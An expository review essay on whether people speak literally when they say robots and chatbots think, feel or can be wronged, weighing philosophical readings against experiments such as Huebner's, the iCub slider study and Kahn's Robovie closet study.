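# Do people literally mean that robots have minds and can be wronged? The experimental evidence

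## What would it mean to call a robot a moral patient literally?

Since at least 2010, psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on how people think and talk about robots. Participants typically read a vignette (a short story about a robot) or watch a video of one. They then rate how far they agree that the robot knows, wants or feels something, or judge whether harming it would be wrong. Psychologists use the term mind perception for judging how much another thing can think or feel, and they usually measure it with ratings like these. Participants often say that robots know and decide things. Some also say that robots feel, and some judge that harming them is wrong.

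The philosopher Hyungrae Noh (2023), in *Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI*, asked how to interpret such answers. Words like "believe" and "pain" seem to apply only to humans and animals, so it is unclear whether they keep their meaning when people use them for machines. Participants may mean exactly what they say. They might also be describing how engineers designed the machine, talking out of habit, feeling sorry for it, or playing along with a story. Noh is asking what people mean and takes no position on the separate question of whether robots in fact have minds or moral standing.

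### Moral patients and moral agents

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it moral concern for its own sake. Moral patiency is the standing of a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while most adults are both. Philosophers have several near-synonyms for being a moral patient. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Moral Status of Animals* uses "morally considerable" for a being that others can wrong, and *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status as mattering morally for one's own sake.

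*Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, gives a two-part test for being a moral patient: moral agents must have obligations about how they treat the thing, and they must have those obligations for its own sake. People probably have a duty not to slash a painting in a museum, but they owe that duty to the owner and to everyone who might enjoy the painting, so the painting fails the second part and is not a moral patient.

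Experimenters sometimes use a looser definition. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people perceive different AI systems, defines moral patiency as "the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly". But someone who lets a borrowed car rust has arguably treated it wrongly, even though the person they have wronged is the lender. A participant who says that somebody treated a robot wrongly could likewise be thinking of the robot's owner.

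People also respond to machines in ways that distinguish being a moral agent from being a moral patient. Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents without attributing consciousness or free will to them. They also spread responsibility across the users, programmers and manufacturers. So a person who blames a machine for an accident isn't necessarily saying that the machine can be wronged.

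### Words for thinking, feeling and being wronged

These experiments use three kinds of terms. Agency-terms describe thinking and acting, such as "know", "believe" and "decide". Emotion-terms describe feeling, such as "pain", "fear" and "happy". Moral-patiency-terms imply that something can be wronged, as in "it should not be harmed". The philosopher Bryce Huebner presented participants with sentences containing agency-terms or emotion-terms. Scientific American gives as examples "It believes that triangles have three sides" for agency and "It feels happy when it gets what it wants" for emotion.

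We have no reason to expect the same answer for all three families of terms. Someone could literally think that a robot knows where the door is and still be speaking loosely when they call it sad. Noh reaches roughly this conclusion. He takes agency terms literally, and he takes emotion and moral-patiency terms as expressions of the speaker's empathy.

The families are connected, though. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and many people would probably ask the same about robots. Agreeing that a robot feels pain would give them most of the grounds they need to agree that people can wrong it, while agreeing that it knows some geometry would give them none.

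Noh uses the term "AI robots" for humanoid and other robots, chatbots and voice assistants. People may well talk differently about a humanoid that recoils from a blow than about a voice that reads out the weather, so it matters which kind of machine a given study used.

### Two people who say "you should not harm dogs"

Words can spread to new things without changing their meaning much. Noh's example is "marriage", which traditionally applied only to opposite-sex couples and now includes same-sex couples. A word once used only for humans may therefore keep its meaning when people apply it to robots. But sometimes the meaning does change, and you can't tell from the sentence alone.

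Suppose a follower of Immanuel Kant and a utilitarian each say "you should not harm children" and "you should not harm dogs". By the first sentence, both mean that harming a child wrongs the child, but they mean different things by the second. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work "does not fail in his duty to the dog" but damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. So the Kantian, in Noh's telling, means that you owe it to yourself to cultivate good dispositions, and that harming dogs gets in the way. The utilitarian, for whom any being that can suffer counts morally, means that harming a dog wrongs the dog.

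This contrast slightly simplifies both views. Modern Kantians do not all agree with Kant about animals. Christine Korsgaard holds that animals are proper objects of moral concern, partly because so much of what people ask others to respect, such as the wish to avoid pain, comes from their own animal nature. Utilitarians, for their part, don't need the idea of wronging anybody. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can just say that the dog's suffering must be counted in deciding which act is best, though they can also say that leaving it out wrongs the dog. The example still works, because either way the utilitarian objects for the dog's sake and Noh's Kantian does not.

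If a robot takes the dog's place, one participant might judge that kicking it is wrong because kicking things that look alive makes people callous, and another because the robot would suffer. Both would tick the same box, but only the second would be treating the robot as a moral patient.

### Interpreting speakers and justifying them

Noh distinguishes interpreting speakers, which means finding out which concept they express, from justifying them, which means finding out whether they are entitled to apply that concept where they do. He illustrates justification with a dispute about brains.

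Neuroscientists often describe the brain the way other people describe a person. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker say they think such descriptions are nonsense. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of their examples: Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Glock's *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* (2020) defends Bennett and Hacker and reconstructs their argument as follows.

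1. A psychological word applies meaningfully to a thing only if that thing could meet the criteria for the word. Criteria, in this sense, are evidence that belongs to the word's very meaning. Someone who had no idea that crying out counts in favour of "she is in pain" would not understand "pain".
2. For psychological words, the criteria are human behaviour or behaviour that resembles it.
3. Neither a brain nor any part of one can behave like that.
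4. So psychological words do not apply meaningfully to brains.

According to the argument, only the kind of thing that could show pain can be in pain. This does not reduce pain to pain behaviour, since a person can still hide pain or fake it. On this view, "Mary's brain decided" is neither true nor false, unlike "Mary decided", because taken literally it has no meaning.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends the scientists' choice of words on the grounds that the same mathematical models fit human and nonhuman decision-making. In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, she argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards, and adds that neuroscientists who know of it do not endorse it. Glock replies that astronomers can model the planets with Kepler's laws, yet nobody concludes that the planets are deliberately following them. He also thinks Figdor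 is proposing new concepts, whereas Bennett and Hacker are describing the ones people already have.

Glock notes that Bennett and Hacker mean their objection to apply to computers too, but a humanoid robot is a harder case for them than a brain. Their argument rests on behaviour, and engineers can build a robot that limps and cries out, which a brain cannot do. So by the argument's own standard, "the robot is in pain" seems at least meaningful, even if it is false. Glock also allows that the rules for psychological words may have changed somewhat for computers.

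Noh describes the dispute in a slightly misleading way when he writes that the meaning of "decide" changes between humans and brains if Bennett and Hacker are right, and stays the same if Figdor is right. Bennett and Hacker's complaint applies only if neuroscientists are using "decide" in its ordinary sense. As Glock says, a scientist who announced a special technical sense of the word and stuck to it would make no category mistake. So someone can mean a word literally and still misapply it. That is a good reason to separate interpreting what speakers mean from judging whether they are entitled to say it, and Noh's question about robots is one of interpretation.

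He does think that what people mean by their claims can affect whether those claims are justified. On Mark Coeckelbergh's relational approach, a robot's moral standing comes from people's relations with it, and the way people talk shapes those relations. If ordinary speakers mean their words literally, a defender of this approach could count that as prima facie evidence that robots are psychological or moral beings. It would be weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already accept the approach, because people can speak sincerely and literally about things that don't exist, as they once did about witches.

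### Five readings of one sentence

Noh's test case, from a 2010 study by Huebner, is a participant who strongly agrees that a robot feels pain if it is damaged in some way. Noh observes that Huebner seems to have assumed that such a participant is expressing the ordinary concept of pain. On this literal reading, the speaker expresses the same concept about a robot as about a human, whether or not the claim is true. On a non-literal reading, the speaker uses the same word but expresses a different concept.

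Such talk could be non-literal in four ways. On the technical view, speakers are describing how the robot is designed to function. On the habit view, they are following ingrained social habits without noticing. On the emotion view, they are expressing their own empathetic feelings. Noh discusses these three and writes that they cover every plausible non-literal interpretation he had come across. The fourth is fictionalism, on which speakers are saying what holds within a story or pretence about the robot, much as a theatre audience can say that Hamlet is angry without supposing that the actor is. Fictionalism fits naturally with Clark and Fischer's proposal that social robots are depictions of social agents, which they defend against their commentators in *On depicting social agents* (2023).

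| Reading | What the speaker means by "the robot feels pain if it is damaged" |
|---|---|
| Literal | Damage hurts the robot, in the sense in which an injury hurts a person. |
| Technical view | If something damages the robot, its program makes it behave as if it were in pain. |
| Habit view | "It feels pain" is just what one says about anything that acts hurt. |
| Emotion view | I feel for the robot when I think of someone damaging it. |
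| Fictionalism | In the story we are going along with, the robot is a character who feels pain. |

The paraphrase for the habit view is the least natural of the five, because someone who says "thank you" to a cash machine out of habit isn't trying to tell it anything. On Noh's technical view, speakers explicitly intend to use the word in a technical sense, so researchers could test that reading by asking them what they mean and expecting something like that view's paraphrase. But speakers who follow a habit without noticing would not recognise the habit view's paraphrase as what they meant.

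People use "empathy" to mean either recognising another's feelings or sharing them. A poker player, for example, may recognise an opponent's fear without sharing it. The emotion view concerns shared feeling, which is called affective empathy. On this view, the sentence about pain is about the speaker, despite its grammar.

The line between the literal reading and the technical view is blurry. Noh counts speakers as literal if the concepts in the two cases are similar, even if not identical, and as non-literal if they are "quite different". This leaves open how similar the concepts must be. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Glock quotes, held that a robot can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead, much as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child meets some of the criteria for that belief and all of the criteria for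 simpler ones, such as that there is a toy car in the room, and that Dennett still needs to explain what "sort of" believing is.

Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, a blog post about her book, splits the technical view along this line. The word, when applied to a nonhuman, refers either to a pattern of behaviour and nothing more, or to a thinner relative of the human capacity. She objects that the thinner version requires first showing which everyday associations of a word like "decide" are essential to deciding, and which merely reflect our familiarity with humans. The same difficulty arises for robot pain. A participant who thinks that a damaged robot has something like pain, only fainter, doesn't clearly belong in either the first or the second row of the table. If they tick the middle of a rating scale, nobody can tell them from a participant who is unsure.

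### False claims and non-literal ones

A claim can be literal and still be false. A child who says that the moon is following the car means it, and is wrong. So even if robots obviously don't feel pain, it doesn't follow that people who say they do can't really mean it. Figdor's position on neurons is similar. As the review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains it, a scientist who writes that neurons predict could be wrong about neurons and still be using the word for the same thing that children do when they predict.

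Non-literal claims can also be true or false. An astronomer who says the sun has gone down is right, though the sun hasn't moved in the way the words suggest. The technical paraphrase in the table is true of a robot that engineers programmed to recoil and whimper, but false of an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner.

Facts about the robot therefore cannot settle on their own whether people mean the claim literally. If an engineer opened the robot and found nothing in it that could feel, that would refute any participant who meant the claim literally, but it would not show whether any participant did. The relevant evidence has to be about the speakers. For instance, researchers can test whether people take the claim back when asked if they mean it, or whether their answers depend on what they learn about the robot or on how sorry they feel for it.

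Charity gives us some reason to read people as speaking figuratively when they would otherwise be mistaken about machines, especially if the mistake would be bizarre. But people sincerely hold many false beliefs, and if we treated every error as a figure of speech, we could never find out that anyone was wrong.

Dennett's term "the intentional stance" means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Figdor points out that the "as if" does not make the stance non-literal by definition, because the stance does not distinguish between humans and nonhumans. On Dennett's account, people take it towards one another too. Taking the stance towards a robot also leaves open whether a person believes the robot's mental states are real. The philosopher of science Edoardo Datteri uses a separate term, the folk-ontological stance, for what the person believes about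 that. For example, a chess player can work out a program's next move by asking what it wants to capture, without having an opinion on whether the wanting is real.

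## Do people say that robots think, and do they say that robots feel?

Research on mind perception takes much of its vocabulary from an online survey that included one robot. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters. These were a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult man, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, the visitor, and the robot Kismet. Each survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which of the two was "more capable of feeling afraid or fearful". Visitors answered on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

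The visitors knew Kismet from a picture and a few lines of text. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports that the text presented Kismet as a "sociable" robot that "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles". The description therefore already applied a mental verb, "perceives", to the robot.

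Gray and colleagues then found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. They named the first group Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. They named the second Agency, which included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Theriault and Young (2014) illustrate the distinction with a robot, which we may see as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

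Experience roughly corresponds to emotion-terms, and Agency roughly to agency-terms. Thought, consciousness and desire were each associated with both Experience and Agency. For thought, the association was 0.73 with Agency and 0.68 with Experience, where 1 would be a perfect match. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and Agency for only 8%.

Every question in the survey was a comparison, so the answers can't show that anyone believes a robot thinks. A visitor who believed that Kismet remembers nothing could still have rated it equal to the dead woman in memory.

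Gray and colleagues also asked which character it would be more painful for the visitor to harm, and which would more deserve punishment for causing a death. Answers about harm correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) and weakly with Agency (0.26), while answers about punishment correlated strongly with Agency (0.82) and weakly with Experience (0.22). They concluded that people link Experience to being a moral patient and Agency to being a moral agent. That may be right, but they asked about the visitor's own pain at causing harm, and someone could find it painful to smash a childhood toy without thinking they had wronged it.

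### Belief, pain and happiness

In Huebner's 2010 experiments, each participant considered one of four beings: a human with a human brain, a human with a computer processor in place of the brain, a robot with a human brain, or a robot with a processor. Participants rated sentences about that being on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In the first experiment, 95 people rated a sentence about belief ("David believes that 2+2=4") and one about feeling pain when damaged. In the second, 109 people rated sentences saying that the being believes that triangles have three sides and that it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

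The belief ratings did not differ reliably between the four beings in either experiment, but people rated pain reliably higher for the ordinary human than for any of the other three.

Huebner also sorted the answers into agree, disagree and neither, and tested whether the three were equally common. For the robot with a processor, only one set of counts fits each test statistic, so the 25 answers about belief must have split 16, 9 and 0, and the 25 about pain 14, 6 and 5. The statistics don't show which count belongs to which answer. But people rated the robot's belief about as high as the human's and its pain much lower, so very probably 16 of the 25 agreed that the robot believes and 14 disagreed that it feels pain. By the same arithmetic, the 28 answers about belief in the second experiment split 21, 5 and 2, and the 28 about happiness split 11, 11 and 6, so no answer about happiness had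 a majority.

There was no clear majority on whether the two beings that mixed human and machine feel pain. For the human with a processor, 11 participants agreed that he feels pain, 8 disagreed and 6 neither agreed nor disagreed. For the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither.

Huebner's groups were small, with 22 to 29 people in each. Participants accepted belief more readily than pain or happiness overall, but he did not find that the gap was reliably wider for some beings than for others (p = 0.130 for pain and 0.159 for happiness). His experiments therefore fit the idea that people avoid applying emotion terms to robots in particular, but they do not quite establish it.

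The refusal of some people to say that the robot feels pain is some evidence of what they meant by "pain", because many of them would have had no reason to disagree if they had taken the sentence as the technical view suggests. Huebner reports that when the philosopher Justin Sytsma asked people why a simple robot could not feel pain, they tended to answer that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological, which are reasons for denying that it hurts. These answers don't show what the people who agreed had in mind, and the dispute is about what those people meant.

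### How to read a rating

Suppose that one group of people rates "the robot feels pain" on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"), and their average is 2.0. A second group sees a robot that whimpers, and their average is 2.8. With enough participants this difference would be statistically significant, and a researcher might report that whimpering "increases the attribution of pain". But 2.8 is still well below the midpoint of 4, so on average the second group also disagrees, only less firmly.

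Different sets of answers can also produce the same average of 2.8. Eight of the ten people might have answered 2 and the other two 6, in which case two people now agree that the robot feels pain. Or most of them might have moved from 2 to 3, in which case nobody agrees. Huebner points out that an average of 3 on his five-point scale could mean that everyone was ambivalent, or that some people strongly agreed while others strongly disagreed. We need the counts, or at least the spread of the answers, to find out whether anybody agreed.

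This matters for the dispute about meaning, because asking what people mean by "the robot feels sad" is of little use if they have just declined to say it. Noh recognizes this in places, as when he describes one of his main pieces of evidence, Wang and Krumhuber's comparison of sales robots with caregiving robots, as a difference in how often participants disagreed.

Comparing raw scores across studies is also risky. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for good questionnaires measuring how far people attribute minds to humanoid robots, kept 11, and found that the field has no standard instrument. A score of 4 may mean a neutral answer to a statement in one study and a moderate amount of some capacity in another.

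### The robot iCub, with two descriptions to choose from

Researchers can also offer people a mechanical description and a mental one, and see which they prefer. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short scenarios about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each scenario was a sequence of three photographs above a slider, with a mechanical description at one end and a mental one at the other. Noh gives "iCub classifies cubes by color" and "iCub would like to keep this cube" as examples. Participants moved the slider towards the description they found more plausible. The slider started at 50, and scores ran from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

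The average was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards the mechanical descriptions. Averages for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 for the most mechanical to 78.16 for the most mental, and nine of the 34 were above 50.

Marchesi and colleagues' list of averages suggests that scenarios scored higher when iCub was with one human than when it was alone. The 21 scenarios with no human averaged about 35, and only one passed 50. The 11 with one human averaged about 54, and eight passed 50. (Two scenarios had two humans, and both scored low.) Marchesi and colleagues concluded that it made no difference whether iCub was alone or with people, but they tested whether answers to the scenarios with people clustered together statistically, not whether those scenarios scored higher. The sentences also differed between scenarios, so the human may not be the cause, but it would be unsurprising if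 people found "iCub wants" more natural when there was somebody for iCub to want something from.

Participants' answers varied widely around the middling average. For most scenarios the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average, was between 30 and 42 points. Its maximum on a 0–100 scale is about 50, reached only if half the participants choose one extreme and half the other. One scenario had an average of 50.28 and a standard deviation of 41.71, so many participants must have moved the slider far towards opposite ends. Marchesi and colleagues found the same polarisation when they pooled the answers of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots.

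Of those 89 people, 62 (69.7%) had an average score on the mechanical side and 27 (30.3%) on the mental side. Noh overstates this by writing that nearly half of the participants chose the intentional stance. Even the 27 were not strongly committed to the view that iCub has a mind, since their average was 58. The same people seem to have switched between mechanical and mental descriptions from one scenario to the next.

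On agency-terms, Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the average was significantly above 0, but this rules out only the possibility that people always chose the purely mechanical end. The scenarios that scored above 50 are better evidence that people sometimes prefer mental language for a robot. Still, people can prefer one sentence to another without asserting it. A participant might have thought that iCub neither wants the cube nor is sorting by colour, and picked the less implausible description.

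The questionnaire did not perfectly separate mental from mechanical descriptions. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without knowing that they described a robot. The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the supposedly mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle, and the researchers then rewrote 15 of the sentences. They also tried to make a comparison version about a human instead of iCub, but participants found it strange to read about a person in mechanical terms. The questionnaire focused on states like belief and desire, so it provides little evidence about pain or fear.

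### A robot that decides to paint

People are less willing to apply agency terms, such as "wanted" and "believed", to a robot when it is an artist. Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, asked 254 Americans to read a vignette about either a human or a robot with artificial intelligence "that can make decisions autonomously". In one version, the agent "decides to create a piece of art" and splashes paint onto a canvas. In another, it knocks the paint over while cleaning. Participants rated five statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"), including "The agent wanted to make a painting", "The agent believed they were making a painting" and "The agent intentionally made a painting".

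The ratings for all three statements were clearly above the midpoint when a human had decided to paint, but none was significantly above it when a robot had. To compare results across questions, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. The human's ratings were higher than the robot's by a d of 1.65 for wanting, 1.55 for believing and 1.06 for intending.

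This result is strange because the vignette stated that the robot decided to create a piece of art, yet participants as a group did not agree that it intentionally made a painting. One explanation is that they read "decides" loosely, to mean that the program selected an action, but took "intentionally" more seriously when they had to rate it themselves. If so, the result supports the technical view for "decides" but the literal reading for "intentionally". Another explanation is that they accepted that the robot made a decision but thought that making art takes a special kind of intention. Mikalonytė and Kneer did not ask participants to explain their answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

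Mikalonytė and Kneer had expected higher ratings and suspected that they were low because splashing paint doesn't look very purposeful. They ran the experiment again with 257 new participants and a painting that looked like a realistic landscape. The gaps between human and robot shrank to 1.04 for wanting, 1.05 for believing and 0.77 for intending. However, when they analysed both experiments together, the type of painting had no reliable effect on the ratings of mental states, so the gaps may have shrunk by chance.

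Participants rated the robot lower than the human on some questions but not all. In the landscape experiment, they called the robot's painting art about as readily as the human's (d = 0.09), but were far less willing to say that an artist had made it (d = 1.19).

Noh infers from these experiments that people's willingness to apply agency-terms to robots depends on the term, and that they accept artistic beliefs and intentions less readily than others. This is plausible, but Mikalonytė and Kneer asked only about the painting, so the comparison with non-artistic beliefs relies on other studies, which used different robots and scales.

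### Does the pattern hold across studies?

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies for *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022) and found that researchers defined and measured the phenomenon in very different ways. Most studies found that people attribute mental states more to humans than to robots, though some found little difference. The reviewers also noticed that attributions to robots tend to be stronger when researchers measure nonverbal behavior, such as where people look when they anticipate a robot's next move.

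Appearance matters too. In the brain-imaging study *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical-looking robot and a computer algorithm. The study reports that players attributed more of a mind to the more human-like opponents, and that how social an opponent seemed mattered at least as much as how human it looked.

Most of these experiments relied on stories, pictures or videos, but Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Perception at Play*, used live performers. They sat 160 people in front of a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time. Behind it, either a human actor or the humanoid robot Pepper waved, saluted, blew a kiss, jogged or mimed driving a car. After each action, participants chose between "high" and "low" agency. They chose "high" about as often for Pepper as for the human (p = 0.248), although they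 took longer to answer for Pepper.

Participants put the robot level with a human on agency, which Pekçetin and colleagues had taught them means "the ability to do". A robot that has just jogged on the spot obviously has some ability to do things, and people can agree to that without thinking that Pepper decided to jog. An operator was controlling it from backstage. Still, the result is in line with earlier studies that Pekçetin and colleagues summarise, in which people attributed Agency to robots and humans to similar degrees but attributed more Experience to humans. Noh sees the same gap in Stuart and Kneer's work on robots and knowledge.

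### Chatbots that know things but don't believe them

Chatbots have no face or body, so people's answers about them can't be a reaction to a robot's looks or gestures. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 470 American adults in November 2024 about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants without specialist knowledge of AI rated, on seven-point scales, how far these systems possess each of 40 capacities. The researchers then grouped the capacities based on these ratings. A "cognitive" group averaged 4.60, an "emotional" group 1.75, and a "physiological" group, which covered bodily states, 1.12.

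Before the survey, most participants had watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average rating of the models' cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and of their emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Both increases are 0.53 of a point, but they left the cognitive rating well into the upper half of the scale and the emotional rating still near the bottom. Reporting only that the companion video made people attribute more emotion to chatbots could therefore mislead readers, because the viewers as a group came nowhere near saying that chatbots have feelings.

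The physiological ratings hardly changed, so the video didn't simply raise people's ratings on every question. The effect also remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, which means viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the survey with 604 new people and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. Some participants had first used answers from a fictitious chatbot, Theta, in a quiz. By design, half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had used Theta gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, against 5.83 for those who hadn't, and the drop was similar among people who saw the tool video. This result is tentative, because the researchers found no reliable drop when they pooled all the video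 groups, but it fits the idea that people's cognitive ratings partly depend on how well they think the system performs.

The ten capacities also show a division within agency terms. The five cognitive capacities (knowing things, remembering things, reasoning, doing computations and having intelligence) averaged 5.22 in 2025. The other five (having thoughts, having intentions, holding beliefs, having free will and being self-aware) averaged 2.19. Chen and colleagues labelled this second group "emotional" because they had grouped with the emotional capacities in the first survey, but none of them is a feeling.

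The ordinary classification counts "believe" and "intend" as agency-terms, along with "know". Yet these participants grouped "holding beliefs" with the capacities they largely denied to chatbots, whereas most of Huebner's participants seem to have agreed that a robot believes that 2+2=4. The wording may explain some of this difference. Saying that a machine believes a sum means little more than that it has the right answer stored, while "holding beliefs" suggests having convictions. The results for Mikalonytė and Kneer's robot resemble those for the chatbots, as its ratings for believing, wanting and intending were no higher than the midpoint.

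Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that it was premature to divide mental life into just Experience and Agency, and sorted capacities into body, heart and mind instead. Whichever division is used, people accept "know", "remember" and "reason" more readily than "pain", "fear" and "happy", both for robots in stories and for the chatbots they can use at home. Whether they accept "believe", "want" and "intend" depends on what the machine is supposed to believe, want or intend.

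The gap doesn't by itself favour the literal reading. People would answer this way if they thought that a robot literally knows things and literally feels nothing, but also if they used "know" as shorthand for storing information, because engineers build machines to store information and mostly don't build them to be in pain.

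## Which robots do people think it is wrong to harm, and what do those judgments measure?

People can object to smashing a robot even if they deny that it feels pain. In 2009, Melson and colleagues asked children whether it would be OK to throw AIBO, a robot dog, in the garbage or destroy it if they decided they no longer liked it. The researchers took "not OK" to mean that a child gave AIBO moral standing. On questions like these, 76% of the children gave standing to AIBO and 86% to a live dog. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues later pointed out in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012) that a child might say the same about an expensive computer, just because destroying it would be wasteful.

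Someone can agree that "it is wrong to damage it" without treating the robot as a moral patient, something owed concern for its own sake. They may be thinking of the owner, as with a painting in a museum, or worrying, like Noh's Kantian about dogs, that cruelty makes people callous. "It has rights" doesn't imply moral patiency either, because companies have legal rights and few people think that anyone owes a company concern for its own sake. "I would save it" expresses a preference, and people also save photo albums from burning houses. Only "it can be wronged" means that the robot is a moral patient, and someone who believes that could still deny the robot a vote or choose to rescue a child from a fire instead of the robot.

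In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) measured 300 Americans' moral consideration of AIs in eight ways, including support for AI rights and donations to charities. The answers formed three groups, which they named mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. A finding about one of these measures may therefore not hold for another.

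### A robot in a closet, and a robot on the ground

Kahn and colleagues introduced Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels, to 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. For fifteen minutes Robovie talked about an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but when an interviewer later suggested this, 81% of the children disagreed.

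A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied, "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you." Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. On the way in, it said it was scared of the dark closet.

In the interview that followed, 54% of the children judged that shutting Robovie away was "not all right", and 98% judged the same about a person in a similar situation. Every child said that it would be all right to put a broom in there. The share who objected to Robovie's treatment was 57% among the 9-year-olds, 70% among the 12-year-olds and 37% among the 15-year-olds.

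The interviewers also asked why, and 44% of all the children gave a reason that concerned fairness to Robovie or Robovie's well-being. One conceded that Robovie was just a robot, but added that "he has like feelings". When children explained why it was wrong to put someone in the closet, they appealed to welfare about as often for Robovie (50%) as for a person (55%). They appealed to fairness more often for Robovie (35%) than for a person (10%), perhaps because Robovie had just complained of unfairness.

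Kahn and colleagues emphasise a lower figure. They counted a child as reasoning morally only if the child objected, gave a moral reason, and said that putting a robot in a closet would be wrong even in a country where people do it all the time. 31% of the children met this test for Robovie, and 74% met it for a person. The question about another country separates morality from local custom but not concern for Robovie from concern for its owner, so the 44% is the better guide to how many children thought of Robovie as a moral patient. About a quarter of the children also failed the test when asked about a person, though presumably they did not doubt that a person can be wronged.

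The children may have been repeating what Robovie had told them. Robovie had given both reasons, unfairness and hurt feelings, and 88% agreed with its complaint about the game when the interviewer read it back to them. But they had also heard an adult argue the opposite, and many of them agreed with the robot.

The children did not grant Robovie all the rights they would grant a person. Only 14% said that a person cannot own Robovie, and only 11% said that a person cannot sell it. While 33% would let it vote in presidential elections, 42% thought it should be paid for teaching people about coral all day. Their refusal to let Robovie vote is weak evidence against its being a moral patient, since the children cannot vote either. Their answers about ownership are stronger evidence, but people own dogs and still think that a dog can be wronged.

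Most children who said that Robovie could be wronged also said that it had a mind. Of all the children, 64% said that it could be sad and 60% that it had feelings. But Kahn and colleagues also found eight children who scored high on the moral questions and moderate to low on the questions about Robovie's mind and friendship. Either these eight thought that a robot could be wronged without having much of a mind, or they had some other reason to object.

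Unlike Kahn and colleagues, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) tested adults as well as children. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, they gave both the same illustrated stories, in which a boy called Matt pushes Drew onto the ground or calls him a mean name. For some participants Drew was a boy, and for others he was a humanoid robot or a toy bear. Participants said whether what Matt did hurt Drew and, if so, whether it hurt "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot". The researchers scored the answers from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

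| Average rating of how much Drew was hurt (0–3) | 116 children aged 4 to 13 | 156 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| Robot | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 |

The children rated the robot's hurt close to the boy's, and the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). The adults rated the robot about the same as the toy bear. They also thought it had almost no capacity for anger, fear, hunger or happiness (0.34 out of 3), but a fair capacity for self-control, memory, communication and planning (1.79).

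Reinecke and colleagues also asked whether Matt should get in trouble. The adults' ratings were 0.37 of a point lower when the victim was the robot than when it was the boy, and 0.93 lower when it was the bear. So adults who thought the push hurt the robot no more than the bear apparently still wanted more punishment for pushing the robot. This makes more sense if some of them were thinking that robots are expensive and that boys shouldn't break them than if they were all thinking of the victim's suffering.

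In a further experiment, 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged whether it was "okay" or "not okay" for Matt to push Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a bear. Compared with pushing the boy, they rated pushing the robot 0.31 points less wrong and pushing the bear 1.14 points less wrong on the same four-point scale. The gap between robot and boy widened with age. Children who thought a victim more capable of hunger and fear also tended to judge the push more harshly. Reinecke and colleagues concede they cannot tell whether children took "okay" to be about the victim's own value or its value to someone else.

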